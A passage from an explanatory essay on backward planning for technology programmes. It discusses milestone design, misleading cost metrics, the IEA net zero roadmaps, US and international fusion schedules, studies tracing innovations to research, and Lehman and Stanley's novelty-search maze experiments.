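| Result | The battery lasts well | Ten prototype packs go through 500 daily charging cycles in a chamber that simulates the stratosphere |
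| Threshold | Most packs hold up | At least nine packs keep 80% of their capacity |
| Judge | The battery team | A laboratory that gains nothing from either outcome |
| Date | Around 2029 | 30 June 2029 |
| Consequence of a miss | The team reviews its options | The programme switches to lithium-ion batteries and accepts shorter flights |

A milestone should be a result the system needs. "Complete the test programme" is a poor milestone because the team can reach it even if every pack fails.

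Planners should choose the threshold by working out how likely a bad design is to pass by luck. If each pack has only an 80% chance of lasting, at least nine packs in a test of ten will still last about 38% of the time. If the programme tests 30 packs and requires 27 to last, the same design will pass only about 12% of the time. The larger test costs more, so it makes sense where a wrong decision would be expensive.

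The date has to allow for the length of the test. Five hundred daily cycles take more than 16 months, so the packs have to be in the chamber by mid-February 2028. That suggests an earlier milestone for finished packs ready to test. Faster cycling would save time, but it could miss damage that depends on a battery's age.

Planners should agree on who will judge the results and what the consequence will be before they see any results, and the consequence has to be feasible. If nobody has designed an aircraft that can use lithium-ion batteries, the programme can't really switch to them, and managers will probably give the original team another year. A credible decision point may therefore require planners to spend some money on the alternative in advance.

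US law sets such consequences for large public programmes. A major defence programme can't enter full development until an official certifies, on the basis of an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. According to *NASA* (2026), GAO's latest annual review of the agency's major projects, NASA must report to Congress when it expects a project's development cost to exceed the baseline by at least 15% or a milestone to slip by at least six months. If the cost exceeds the baseline by more than 30%, NASA must stop spending on the project after a set period unless Congress reauthorises it.

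### How tracking goes wrong

Programmes often track activity, such as tests run, papers published or money spent, because it is easy to count, but these counts may not show whether the technology is maturing. By March 2008, the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a network of 14 weapon systems, had used five years and $12 billion, about half its planned time and budget. GAO found that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme was cancelled in 2011 for reasons that included immature technology, cost and weak oversight.

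Activity counts help show whether work is on plan. If a team planned 40 tests and has run three, its manager should find out why. But the programme also needs a measure of what the tests have shown.

Progress can also look better than it is when a programme resets its baseline, the plan against which it measures cost and delay. If managers raise a project's budget from $100 million to $140 million and the final cost is $147 million, the project can report a 5% overrun, although it cost 47% more than originally planned. National Space Society's *Government Accountability Office released NASA Assessments of Selected Large-Scale Projects* reproduces an early GAO summary with the same problem. Ten of the 13 NASA projects in the implementation phase had significant cost growth or delays, and their development costs had risen by an average of 13%. The true growth was considerably higher for some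 projects because part of it came before the latest baseline.

Managers sometimes need to reset a baseline because nobody can manage a project against a budget that has become impossible. They should keep the original figures and report progress against both the old and new baselines. They can also record the expected date of each milestone at every review. If a team expects in January to finish the battery in December 2028, and in July expects to finish it in June 2029, the estimated time remaining has not changed after six months of work.

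A measure can even improve while the work gets worse. Between 2023 and 2024, the total cost overrun on NASA's major projects fell from $7.6 billion to $4.4 billion. GAO explains that this was mainly because two projects, the Space Launch System rocket and its ground equipment, had demonstrated their initial capability and left the list. Those two accounted for $3.6 billion of the 2023 overrun. The overrun on the other projects rose from about $4 billion to $4.4 billion.

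The same correction applies to delays. The total delay fell from 20.9 years to 14.5, but the two departing projects had each been four years late. Without them, the total rose from 12.9 years to 14.5. Managers can avoid this mistake by comparing the same projects in both years and listing separately those that joined or left.

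## Energy roadmaps in use: net zero and fusion

Energy planners have used backward planning both for technology that companies already sell and for technology that nobody has yet made work. The best-known plan for existing technology is a global roadmap for ending the energy sector's net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The main example for unproven technology is nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms. Both kinds of plan have fallen behind schedule, mostly for different reasons.

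### How the net zero roadmap was built

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries, most of them wealthy, on energy. Its roadmap *Net Zero by 2050* (2021) covers the world's energy sector, which causes about three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions. The end state is net zero carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industrial processes in 2050, which means the sector may still emit some carbon dioxide if it removes the same amount from the air.

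The agency added several conditions:

- The energy sector has to reach zero by itself, without counting on new forests to absorb its emissions.
- Everyone has electricity and clean cooking equipment by 2030.
- Bioenergy supplies no more than about 100 exajoules a year, to limit the land it takes up.
- Total emissions along the way leave about a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.

To find a route, the agency combined two models it had previously used for separate reports. One simulates energy markets, and the other represents individual technologies in detail. Models like these run forward, year by year, but the exercise was still a backcast because the modellers fixed the result first, then adjusted policies, prices and the pace of construction until the model reached it.

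The early milestones are so demanding because the roadmap limits total emissions. The sector emitted about 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020, and the roadmap's limit for the period from then to 2050 was roughly 460 billion tonnes. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, they would add up to 34 × 30 ÷ 2 = 510 billion tonnes, so they have to fall fastest at the start, to about 21 billion tonnes by 2030.

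The agency set more than 400 milestones, and many of their dates depend on how long equipment lasts. A car typically stays on the road for 15 to 20 years, so sales of new petrol cars have to end around 2035 if few are to remain in 2050. *Net Zero by 2050*, a summary by the campaign group Japan Beyond Coal, highlights the coal milestones for 2021 and 2030 in this table, among others.

| Year | Milestone |
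|---|---|
| 2021 | Governments approve no more coal plants without carbon capture, and no new coal mines or mine extensions |
| 2030 | Advanced economies have closed their coal plants that lack carbon capture |
| 2035 | Dealers sell no new cars with combustion engines |
| 2040 | Electricity generation worldwide reaches net zero |
| 2050 | Solar and wind supply almost 70% of electricity |

Most of the emissions cuts up to 2030 relied on technology that was already on the market. But almost half of the cuts in 2050 relied on technology that was still at the prototype or demonstration stage in 2021, such as advanced batteries and machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air. The roadmap therefore included a large research programme, even though it is mainly about building known equipment faster.

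At the launch, the IEA's *Pathway to critical and formidable goal of net-zero emissions by 2050* called the route viable but "narrow". It also warned that governments' existing pledges, even if fully met, would fall well short of net zero. According to Japan Beyond Coal's summary, they would leave about 22 billion tonnes of emissions in 2050.

### Targets and results

The agency revised the roadmap in September 2023. The share of the 2050 cuts that relied on technology not yet on the market had fallen from almost half to about 35%, partly because companies had begun to commercialise sodium-ion batteries. In the IEA's *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023), advanced economies as a group would reach net zero by 2045, China by 2050 and other developing economies later.

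The agency also changed the intermediate targets. The table compares both sets of 2030 targets with 2024 results, using the agency's rounded figures.

| Measure | 2030 target, set in 2021 | 2030 target, set in 2023 | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity added in a year | 630 gigawatts | About 820 gigawatts | About 550 gigawatts |
| Electric share of new car sales | 60% | About two-thirds | Just over 20% |
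| Carbon dioxide captured in a year | 1.6 billion tonnes | About 1 billion tonnes | Capacity for about 0.05 billion tonnes |
| Low-emission hydrogen made in a year | 150 million tonnes | About 70 million tonnes | Less than 1 million tonnes |

Solar power is close to its original target, six years early. To reach the higher target, yearly additions would have to grow by only about 7% a year. The electric share of car sales would have to grow by about 20% a year, which is difficult but similar to recent growth.

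The other two targets look out of reach. Capacity for capturing carbon dioxide would have to grow twentyfold in six years, about 65% a year. Production of low-emission hydrogen would have to double every year. Engineers know how to do both, so the obstacle is mainly commercial. Solar panels produce electricity, which people already buy, and factories can make millions of identical panels. A carbon capture plant is usually a large, custom-built project that adds to the cost of the facility it is attached to, so few companies will build one unless a government pays them or penalises emissions.

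The 2023 revision raised targets for technologies that were progressing quickly and lowered them for those progressing slowly. That is reasonable where one technology can replace another, as when a country cuts power station emissions with solar panels instead of carbon capture. But cement works release carbon dioxide from limestone, which solar power cannot prevent. A planner who moves targets between technologies therefore has to check that the replacement can cut the same emissions.

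*Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, by the American clean-energy institute RMI, similarly says that fast-improving clean technologies have greatly outpaced the agency's scenarios based on government policies but haven't kept up with its net zero scenario.

### Reading a required path as a forecast

The IEA's net zero roadmap shows what would have to happen to reach the goal, though people often read it as what the agency expects. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2025* presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". Two trace the consequences of different policies, while the net zero scenario is a backcast.

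The 2021 roadmap needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those that companies had already approved. Campaigners quoted this as a reason to stop drilling, but it held only if demand fell as quickly as the roadmap required. If companies stop investing while demand stays high, a shortage is likely.

Critics on the other side argue that the agency's work makes the decline of fossil fuels look more certain than it is. The Institute for Energy Research, an American group that favours fossil fuels, says the agency's outlooks became unrealistic because in 2020 it stopped publishing a scenario based only on current policies. According to Carbon Brief's *IEA*, an analysis of the 2025 edition, some Republicans say the agency has discouraged investment in fossil fuels by showing demand for oil and gas peaking soon.

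This complaint has some merit. When the IEA launched its 2023 update, it predicted that coal, oil and gas would all peak within the decade even without new climate policies. The agency has since moved away from that prediction. In the 2025 edition's scenario of current and planned policies, demand for natural gas grows into the 2030s.

The agency restored the current-policies scenario in 2025, but readers can mistake it for a forecast too. RMI points out that the scenario assumes new technologies will spread more slowly than they have in recent years. To work out what will probably happen, readers have to judge which assumptions are realistic, however neutral a scenario's name sounds.

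### Assumptions about cost and behaviour

The 2021 roadmap required annual clean energy investment to reach about $4 trillion by 2030. It also assumed that people would change their habits. For example, drivers would keep to 100 kilometres an hour on motorways, households would heat their homes to no more than about 20°C, and long-haul holiday flights would not exceed their 2019 level. Critics can fairly object that a model's totals can add up even when they depend on measures that no parliament would pass, such as a speed limit.

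The agency examined some of these assumptions. The 2021 roadmap included alternative calculations in which people didn't change their behaviour, bioenergy supplied less, or companies captured less carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. In each case other technologies had to do more, usually at a higher cost. These calculations show how much the plan depends on each assumption, but not whether the assumption is realistic. Judging that would take evidence from outside the model, such as how drivers responded when a country lowered its speed limit.

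Cost projections have been easier to check because they can be compared with market prices every year. Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper, while hydrogen made with renewable electricity has stayed more expensive than many planners expected. In 2025, worldwide investment in clean energy was about $2.2 trillion, a little over half of what the roadmap required for 2030.

### A target that outlives its path

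The most serious criticism is that the agency still publishes a route to net zero in 2050 although the original route is no longer possible. Between 2020 and 2024, the energy sector emitted about 180 of the 460 billion tonnes that the 2021 roadmap allowed until 2050. Emissions reached a record of nearly 38 billion tonnes in 2024. Even if they had fallen in a straight line from then to zero in 2050, they would have totalled about 490 billion tonnes, far more than the remaining 280 billion or so.

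The policies that governments have adopted or planned would not produce anything like that fall. Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) reported that large cuts were "nowhere in sight" in either of the IEA's policy-based scenarios. The agency puts warming by 2100 at almost 3°C in one and about 2.5°C in the other.

The agency has responded by relaxing a different part of the end state, the temperature limit, which has let it keep the 2050 date in all three versions of the roadmap. In the 2021 net zero scenario, warming never exceeded 1.5°C. It peaked at just under 1.6°C in the 2023 version, and in the 2025 edition it peaks at about 1.65°C around 2050, then declines slowly.

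The agency argues for continuing because delay makes the goal harder to reach but not meaningless. In 2023 it calculated that slow action before 2030 could mean removing about 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air every year in the second half of the century. In Scoop's *Big Miss By The IEA In Latest WEO Report*, campaigners criticise the agency for giving too little weight to the goal and argue that the world can still get back below 1.5°C with political will.

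Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different goals. Staying below 1.5°C and returning to it after several decades above it are different outcomes, particularly for people on low-lying coasts. A net zero scenario is still useful for measuring how far behind the world is. But when planners relax a condition to keep a date, they should announce that the end state has changed and give the people who accepted the original goal a chance to reconsider it.

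### The 1976 fusion plan

Fusion planners face a harder problem because nobody has yet built a machine that does what their end state requires. A reactor has to heat hydrogen to about 100 million degrees and confine it long enough for it to fuse into helium and release more energy than the reactor uses. The fuel is usually a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Most designs hold the hot gas, called plasma, in a magnetic field. The most developed design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that Soviet researchers invented.

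In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the Department of Energy, published its plan for reaching a demonstration fusion power plant, *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. Unusually, the plan gives no single date. ERDA's planners reasoned that other people would decide how much the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it, so they drew up five programmes, which they called Logics. The costs below, in 1978 dollars, cover the period from 1978 until the demonstration plant opens. The yearly averages are calculated from the totals.

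| Programme | Demonstration plant | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Basic research at a fixed level | Perhaps never | Not given | Not given |
| II. Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| V. Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

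Going faster made the programme cheaper up to a point. Laboratories cost money to run every year, so a programme that finishes five years earlier saves five years of salaries and electricity. These savings account for most of the cost difference between Logics III and IV. Logic V costs more than Logic IV because it calls for many more machines to be built at the same time, including some that would turn out to be unnecessary, and its construction costs are nearly twice as high.

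The planners also worked in both directions. In "roll-forward" planning, they started with existing experiments and considered what to build next. In "roll-back" planning, they started with a detailed description of the demonstration plant and worked out which tests it required. Roll-back planning produced a list of 21 areas, from controlling impurities in the plasma to maintaining the plant. Each area had to pass through four kinds of test, ending with a full-scale prototype.

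Decision points came in 1979 for tokamaks, 1982 for magnetic mirrors and 1985 for the remaining designs. At each, assessors would rate the physics and the engineering separately as good, fair or poor, and the ratings would help decide which machine to build next. On the optimistic route for tokamaks under Logic III, the programme would skip an intermediate machine and open the demonstration plant in 1995. On the pessimistic route, it would add another experiment and open the plant in 2005. If the results were poor, the programme would reassess tokamaks in 1982 instead of building the next machine.

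The plan therefore separated two causes of delay in advance. Technical results could move the date by ten years at a fixed level of funding, and changes in funding could move it by fifteen years or more, or postpone the plant indefinitely. The planners admitted that they couldn't calculate how the risk of failure differed between the programmes. A faster programme would start some machines before earlier ones had produced results, but its bigger budget would also pay for more alternatives.

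### What was funded and what it achieved

Congress turned the plan into law in 1980, calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant around the end of the century. Stephen Dean, who led the team that wrote the 1976 plan, says in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) that the government never carried out the law. He blames the end of the energy crisis, which removed the political reason to hurry. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) gave much the same explanation when it dropped the goal of a working reactor by 2000.

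Logic III required $703 million for 1997, in 1978 dollars. Congress provided $225 million that year, worth roughly $90 million in 1978 dollars, or about an eighth of the requirement. The United States built the first big machine in the plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, but none of the major machines planned to follow it.

With the money it received, the programme built TFTR, which started in December 1982, about a year and a half later than planned. By the mid-1990s, TFTR and its European counterpart, the Joint European Torus (JET), had each produced more than 10 megawatts of fusion power, though only for seconds at most. Dean describes their results as close to "scientific breakeven", the point where fusion releases as much energy as operators put in to heat the plasma. That description is generous, because TFTR's fusion power reached only roughly a quarter of its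 heating power, and JET's about two-thirds.

Later plans repeated the pattern. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040, provided that funding rose immediately and the yearly budget grew from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Dean reports that the 1996 budget was $244 million. A presidential panel had warned in 1995 of a "strong probability" that the planned money would not arrive, according to a summary by AIP, an American association of physics societies. Congress then had TFTR shut down in 1997.

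Dean believes that a compact tokamak proposed for the early 1990s would probably have achieved ignition by 2004, meaning that fusion would have kept the plasma hot without outside heating. He may be right, but he had spent his career promoting fusion, and nobody built the machine. It is also uncertain whether the 1976 plan as a whole would have led to a power plant opening in 1998 if fully funded, because the United States didn't pay for it.

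### ITER's schedule

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, is a better test of technical difficulty because its members have kept funding it. It grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Its members are now China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. ITER should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating power, but it won't generate electricity.

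When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. By 2016 they expected it in 2025. In 2024 the project's managers proposed another schedule:

| Stage | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium–tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

The four-year slip in using deuterium–tritium fuel is a fairer measure of the delay than the nine-year slip in the first row, because the fuel stage means much the same in both schedules and first operation does not. In the 2016 schedule, first operation was a brief, weak test, after which engineers would have spent years installing more equipment. The new schedule puts more of the equipment in before the machine starts, so that it can begin real research.

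Most of the recent causes of delay are problems of engineering and organisation. Large sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the plasma, arrived with edges that didn't fit together accurately enough to weld. Cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked. The French nuclear regulator halted part of the assembly in 2022, and the pandemic disrupted suppliers. Different members make different parts of the machine, sometimes different sections of the same component, which makes such faults more likely and harder to fix. The managers put the additional cost at about €5 billion. Technical delays created this need for money, whereas in the American programme a shortage of money caused the delays.

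### The European roadmap

ITER's schedule matters most to Europe, whose own roadmap depends on it. European laboratories published the first version in 2012, aiming for fusion electricity by 2050. EUROfusion, the consortium that coordinates their research, revised it in 2018. The roadmap has eight "missions", including removing waste heat, finding materials that survive bombardment by neutrons, and producing enough tritium. The missions lead to DEMO, a demonstration plant that, in the 2018 version, would supply a few hundred megawatts of electricity around or soon after the middle of the century.

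The designers of DEMO want to see how ITER's plasma behaves with deuterium–tritium fuel before they commit to a final design. That puts ITER on the critical path, so a four-year delay to ITER delays DEMO by about four years unless the designers accept more risk. Europe can still work on materials in the meantime, because the tests planned at IFMIF-DONES, a neutron source in Granada, Spain, don't depend on ITER's results.

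### The American roadmap of 2025 and 2026

The United States has chosen a much earlier date. In October 2025, U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2025) set out a strategy to bring commercial fusion power to the grid by the mid-2030s. The department released what it calls the final version on 9 June 2026. American targets have moved as follows:

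| Plan | What it promises | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERDA, 1976 (Logic III) | Demonstration plant | 1998 | 22 |
| Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, 1990 | Demonstration plant | 2025 | 35 |
| Department of Energy advisers, 2020 | Basis for a pilot plant | By the 2040s | About 20 |
| National Academies, 2021 | Pilot plant | 2035–2040 | 14–19 |
| Department of Energy, 2025 | Commercial power on the grid | Mid-2030s | About 10 |

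The main reason for the new optimism is private money. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) reports that fusion companies raised nearly $9 billion between 2021 and 2025. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, also became the first laboratory to release more energy from fusion than its lasers delivered to the fuel. The reaction lasted less than a billionth of a second, and the lasers used far more electrical energy than they delivered.

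The U.S. government no longer plans to build fusion power plants itself. Under the Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026), companies build the plants, and the government aims to provide the test facilities and research they need in common. The roadmap divides the work into six areas, including structural materials, the fuel cycle and the engineering of a whole plant, and schedules actions over 2–3, 3–5 and 5–10 years. It also shows when 13 companies expect to finish their own machines. Those dates come from the companies, which have to attract investors.

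The roadmap does not commit the department to any funding, and its milestones depend on partnerships with companies and on what Congress provides. Marshall (2026), in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*, reported that the administration's 2027 budget would cut fusion funding by roughly $40 million, about 5% of the $790 million the main fusion programme received in 2025. MeriTalk's *DOE Pledges $135 Million for Fusion Technologies* describes a separate 18-month commitment by ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research.

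The new roadmap is weaker than ERDA's 1976 plan in that it does not give the yearly cost of meeting each date. ERDA's figures let Congress see that the budget it had chosen made the 1998 date impossible. If the department misses its mid-2030s target, it will be harder to tell whether it failed to do the work or never had the money.

### Separating the causes of delay

The simplest way to separate the causes of delay is to check whether a delayed task ever started. The United States never built the machines in its plan, so most of its delay between 1980 and 2000 can be attributed to a lack of money. ITER's members have built most of their machine, so its recent delays come mainly from manufacturing, assembly and regulation.

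The delay in solving the hardest remaining problems has mixed causes. The critical gaps in the department's 2026 roadmap include breeding and handling the fuel, and developing materials that can withstand fusion conditions. Both were on ERDA's list of 21 areas. ERDA planned a $500 million reactor to test this kind of engineering, which would have opened in 1988 under Logic III, but the government never built it. As a result, researchers still lack the evidence to tell how difficult the problems are. The problems may be solved within a few years of the first realistic tests, or they may turn out to be the main obstacle to commercial fusion.

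Planners can make later delays easier to explain by dating such tasks from when the work can begin. For example, "qualify a wall material eight years after the neutron source opens" is a technical estimate, while "open the neutron source by 2032" is mainly a commitment to fund and build it. If the material is late, anyone can then check whether the source opened late or the qualification took longer than estimated.

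## What backward planning assumes, and what the record shows

A backward plan can be logical and still fail because it relies on a false assumption. The American fusion plan of 1976, for example, relied on political interest that disappeared when the energy crisis ended. Planners who work backward usually make five assumptions, and they can test each one before spending much money.

| Assumption | Test |
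|---|---|
| People can recognise the end state | Describe several possible outcomes, including near misses, and ask supporters and critics to sort them separately into successes and failures. The two lists should match. |
| Teams can work on its parts separately | Change one part of the design on paper and count how many other teams would have to redo their work. |
| Planners can name the needed knowledge in advance | Take a finished project in the same field and check how many of the results it used were in its original plan. |
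| The surroundings change more slowly than the plan | List the outside conditions the plan relies on, and check how often each has changed over a past period of the same length. |
| Someone can act on the plan | Name the organisation that will take the first step, the budget it will use and the date it will decide. |

A backward plan that fails a test may still be usable. If changing one part would force every other team to start again, the planners can give the interdependent parts to a single team. If outside conditions change often, they can plan for a shorter period, because a 20-year plan that needs every American president's support has to keep it through five presidential elections.

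The assumption about knowledge is the hardest to check, because planners can't list discoveries that nobody has made. Three studies from the 1960s and 1970s provide some evidence by tracing finished innovations back to the research behind them.

### Project Hindsight

In Project Hindsight, the US Department of Defense examined 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a radar and a transport aircraft. Where possible, teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with an older one that did a similar job. They looked for anything new, then interviewed people until they found who first had each idea. They called each novel idea, together with the work that first tested it, a research event. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 710 events.

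The teams classed 91% of the events as technology, such as a new material or the first demonstration of a device, and 9% as science. Undirected science, which researchers do out of curiosity and not to solve an assigned problem, made up about 0.3% of the events.

The timing of the events is more useful to a planner than these totals. Officials approved development of the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge was already available. About 41% of the events for Lance came after development had started, as did about 60% of those for Minuteman II, a long-range nuclear missile. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering explains that engineers judge a proposed system by extrapolating from experience. They have to extrapolate further for more advanced systems.

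Even so, engineers completed these systems, and more than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on applications had defined the problem. This suggests that planners can often identify problems in advance even when they can't foresee the solutions, which is a good reason to define gaps by the capability needed and to schedule time for research that nobody has thought of yet.

The developers of two naval mines, the Mark 56 and Mark 57, did leave time. They worked at a steady level of effort through a prototype stage and started production only after a prototype had worked. Their research events were spread fairly evenly over the years, with no rush after development began.

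### TRACES, and Comroe and Dripps

Many scientists objected to Hindsight's early results. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a 1967 news report, describes federal officials who doubted that the project was directly relevant to whether basic research in general is useful. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in the United States, commissioned its own study.

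*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations:

- magnetic ferrites, ceramic materials that early computers used for memory
- the video tape recorder
- the contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
- matrix isolation, a way of trapping molecules in a frozen solid to study them

The researchers identified about 340 key events, some from as early as the 1850s. They classed about 70% as non-mission research, which scientists did to understand something, without special regard for its use. They classed another 20% as mission-oriented research and the remaining 10% as development.

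In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study of medicine in the journal *Science*. They asked doctors to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating diseases of the heart, blood vessels and lungs. With help from specialists, they picked 529 key articles that had made those advances possible. In 41% of the articles, the scientists showed no interest in any medical problem. Comroe and Dripps classed about 62% of the articles as basic research.

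Supporters of basic research often cited this study, and Smith (1987) returned to it in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*. In 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues concluded that the original study's method was neither reliable nor repeatable. They used citations to trace the research behind advances in newborn intensive care, and classed only 2% to 21% of it as basic.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Hindsight | TRACES | Comroe and Dripps |
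|---|---|---|---|
| Innovations | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations | 10 medical advances |
| Items traced | 710 events | About 340 events | 529 articles |
| How far back | Mostly to 1945 | To the 1850s | No fixed limit |
| Work with no practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% | 41% |

The usual explanation for the different results is the time window. The Hindsight teams looked back about 20 years, or slightly further for science, and curiosity-driven research often takes longer than that to be applied. In the TRACES data, about 70% of the non-mission events, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones, happened more than 20 years before the innovation.

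If TRACES had looked back only 20 years, it would have kept, out of every 100 events, 21 of the 70 non-mission events and about 12 of the 20 mission-oriented ones. If it had also kept all 10 development events, the non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to about 49% (21 ÷ 43). That is still far above 0.3%, so the shorter window can explain only part of the difference.

Much of the remaining difference comes from what the researchers counted. The Hindsight teams recorded only what was new since the previous system. A guided missile depends on Newton's laws, but so did the missile before it, so the teams did not count them. The TRACES researchers chose new kinds of product, which had no close predecessor whose knowledge could be excluded in this way.

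The studies also defined their categories differently. If a physiologist studied how oxygen enters the blood because she wanted to treat lung disease, the Hindsight teams would have called her work directed research, and the TRACES researchers would probably have called it mission-oriented. Comroe and Dripps would have called it basic, because they used that word for any research into how something works, whether or not it had a medical purpose. Their 62% therefore isn't comparable with the 70% from TRACES, although their 41% roughly is. TRACES also had a separate team classify the events for each innovation, without detailed common rules.

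Each sponsor got an answer that suited it. The Department of Defense found that its own directed research supplied most of what it used, while the National Science Foundation found that curiosity-driven research led to useful results. These findings need not be dishonest, because a department that wants a better version of an existing missile is asking a different question from a foundation that wants to know where new industries come from.

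The three studies can't show how to divide a research budget, because they all started from successes. If undirected research supplies 5% of the useful results and receives 5% of the money, it is as productive per dollar as everything else. To compare productivity per dollar, someone would have to trace the failures as well. The studies also count every event equally, so the transistor counts for no more than a better way to weld aluminium. The Hindsight report itself calls it doubtful that people looking for a smaller amplifier could have invented the transistor without knowing the physics of electrons in solids.

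### The argument from stepping stones

If the transistor depended on physics with no obvious connection to amplifiers, a programme aimed at better amplifiers might never have funded that physics. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley make a more general argument in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011). They claim that the steps leading to an ambitious goal usually don't resemble it. People who judge each step by how close it seems to the goal will therefore reject the steps they need. With a woven finger trap, for example, you have to push your fingers further in before you can get them out.

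Some of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where users "breed" pictures. A user picks a favourite from a set of computer-generated images, the program makes variations on it, and other users can continue from the result. People have bred recognisable cars, faces and butterflies. But the picture shortly before the car usually didn't look like a car, and somebody had kept it for another reason. Users who set out to breed a particular object are often frustrated. When researchers gave a computer the finished pictures as targets, the same breeding method could not effectively reproduce them.

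Picbreeder is good evidence that exploration can produce interesting things, but weaker evidence that it is a good way to get a particular thing. Its users made many pictures and noticed the ones that looked like something. Someone who needed a picture of a specific object by a deadline might not have got one.

### The maze experiments

A more controlled test appears in Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*. They used simulated robots, each steered by a small neural network, which had to get through a maze in a fixed time. A program scored the robots, made altered copies of the networks with the best scores, and tried again, up to 250,000 times in each run. The researchers compared three ways of scoring:

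- Objective search rewarded a robot for finishing close to the exit in a straight line, ignoring walls.
- Novelty search rewarded a robot for finishing far from where other robots had finished, wherever the exit was.
- Random selection gave each robot a random score.

The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

| Maze | Objective search | Novelty search | Random selection |
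|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

Both methods always solved the medium maze, but objective search needed about three times as many attempts. The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit, and the route out first led away from the exit. Objective search kept rewarding robots that ended up in the dead ends and did no better than random selection. Novelty search soon stopped rewarding those robots because others had already ended up in the same places.

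The result from the third maze is quoted less often. Two of its outer walls were missing, so robots could wander off into empty space, where every new spot counted as novel. Novelty search succeeded in only 5% of runs, which was not significantly better than objective search.

Lehman and Stanley also tested a simulated two-legged robot. The best walkers from novelty search covered 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for those from objective search. They add that novelty search isn't simply better, and suggest using an objective to refine promising solutions that novelty search finds.

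### How far a maze stands for a research programme

The experiments show convincingly that apparent closeness to the goal can be a bad measure of progress. A programme that ranks projects this way every year may keep funding a dead end, much as the robots got stuck in dead ends near the exit. For instance, a team that needs a much lighter battery may get steady gains from an old design and cancel a new one that starts out worse. To avoid this, planners can ask whether an early project has removed an obstacle or tested an important idea, and compare performance later.

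But backward planning differs from objective search, because the robots' score ignored walls, whereas a planner who works backward looks for the walls and the gaps in them. From the exit of the hard maze, the planner could see that the last stretch of the route comes from an unexpected direction. Backward planning fails in a different way, when the planner can't see far enough back from the goal to connect it to the present.

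Attempts also differ in cost. When novelty search solved the hard maze, it needed about 35,000 attempts on average. Each attempt with a simulated robot costs almost nothing, but a fusion programme may build only a few large machines in half a century. Exploration makes most sense where experiments are cheap and quick. A programme can therefore explore with small experiments and save backward planning for the expensive equipment.

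Research, like the third maze, has no outer walls, so researchers can pursue endless new questions that lead nowhere useful. Funders who reward novelty alone should expect many such projects. They need to limit the field in some way, such as by requiring that the work bear on a broad problem. Novelty search also needed an end state, because the program had to check whether each robot had reached the exit. Planners can likewise use an end state to recognise success without judging every project by how close it is to that state.

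Stanley and Lehman extended their argument to science and society in a 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They accept that planning works for modest goals. It is hard to tell in advance which goals are modest. Landing on the Moon looked extremely ambitious in 1961, but engineers already had rockets, and within about a year they had a route they could break into tasks. Whether specialists can describe such a route is a better test of whether planning will work than how ambitious the goal looks.

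### Reserving money and keeping several routes

The simplest protection is to spend most of the money on the plan and reserve some for work that the plan doesn't call for. Similarly, the US nuclear weapons laboratories can spend roughly 5% to 7% of their budgets on research that their own scientists propose, though it still has to relate to the laboratories' missions.

Someone other than the planners should control part of the reserve. The Hindsight teams studied a sample of important scientific contributions and found that the researchers had commonly moved elsewhere and found new funding because their peers disagreed with their approach. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field needs several sources of money. If a single committee had controlled all the funding, it might have stopped this work.

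Pursuing several independent routes to the same requirement also helps, provided that planners don't compare them too soon, because the best route may at first lead away from the goal.

### Adaptive pathways

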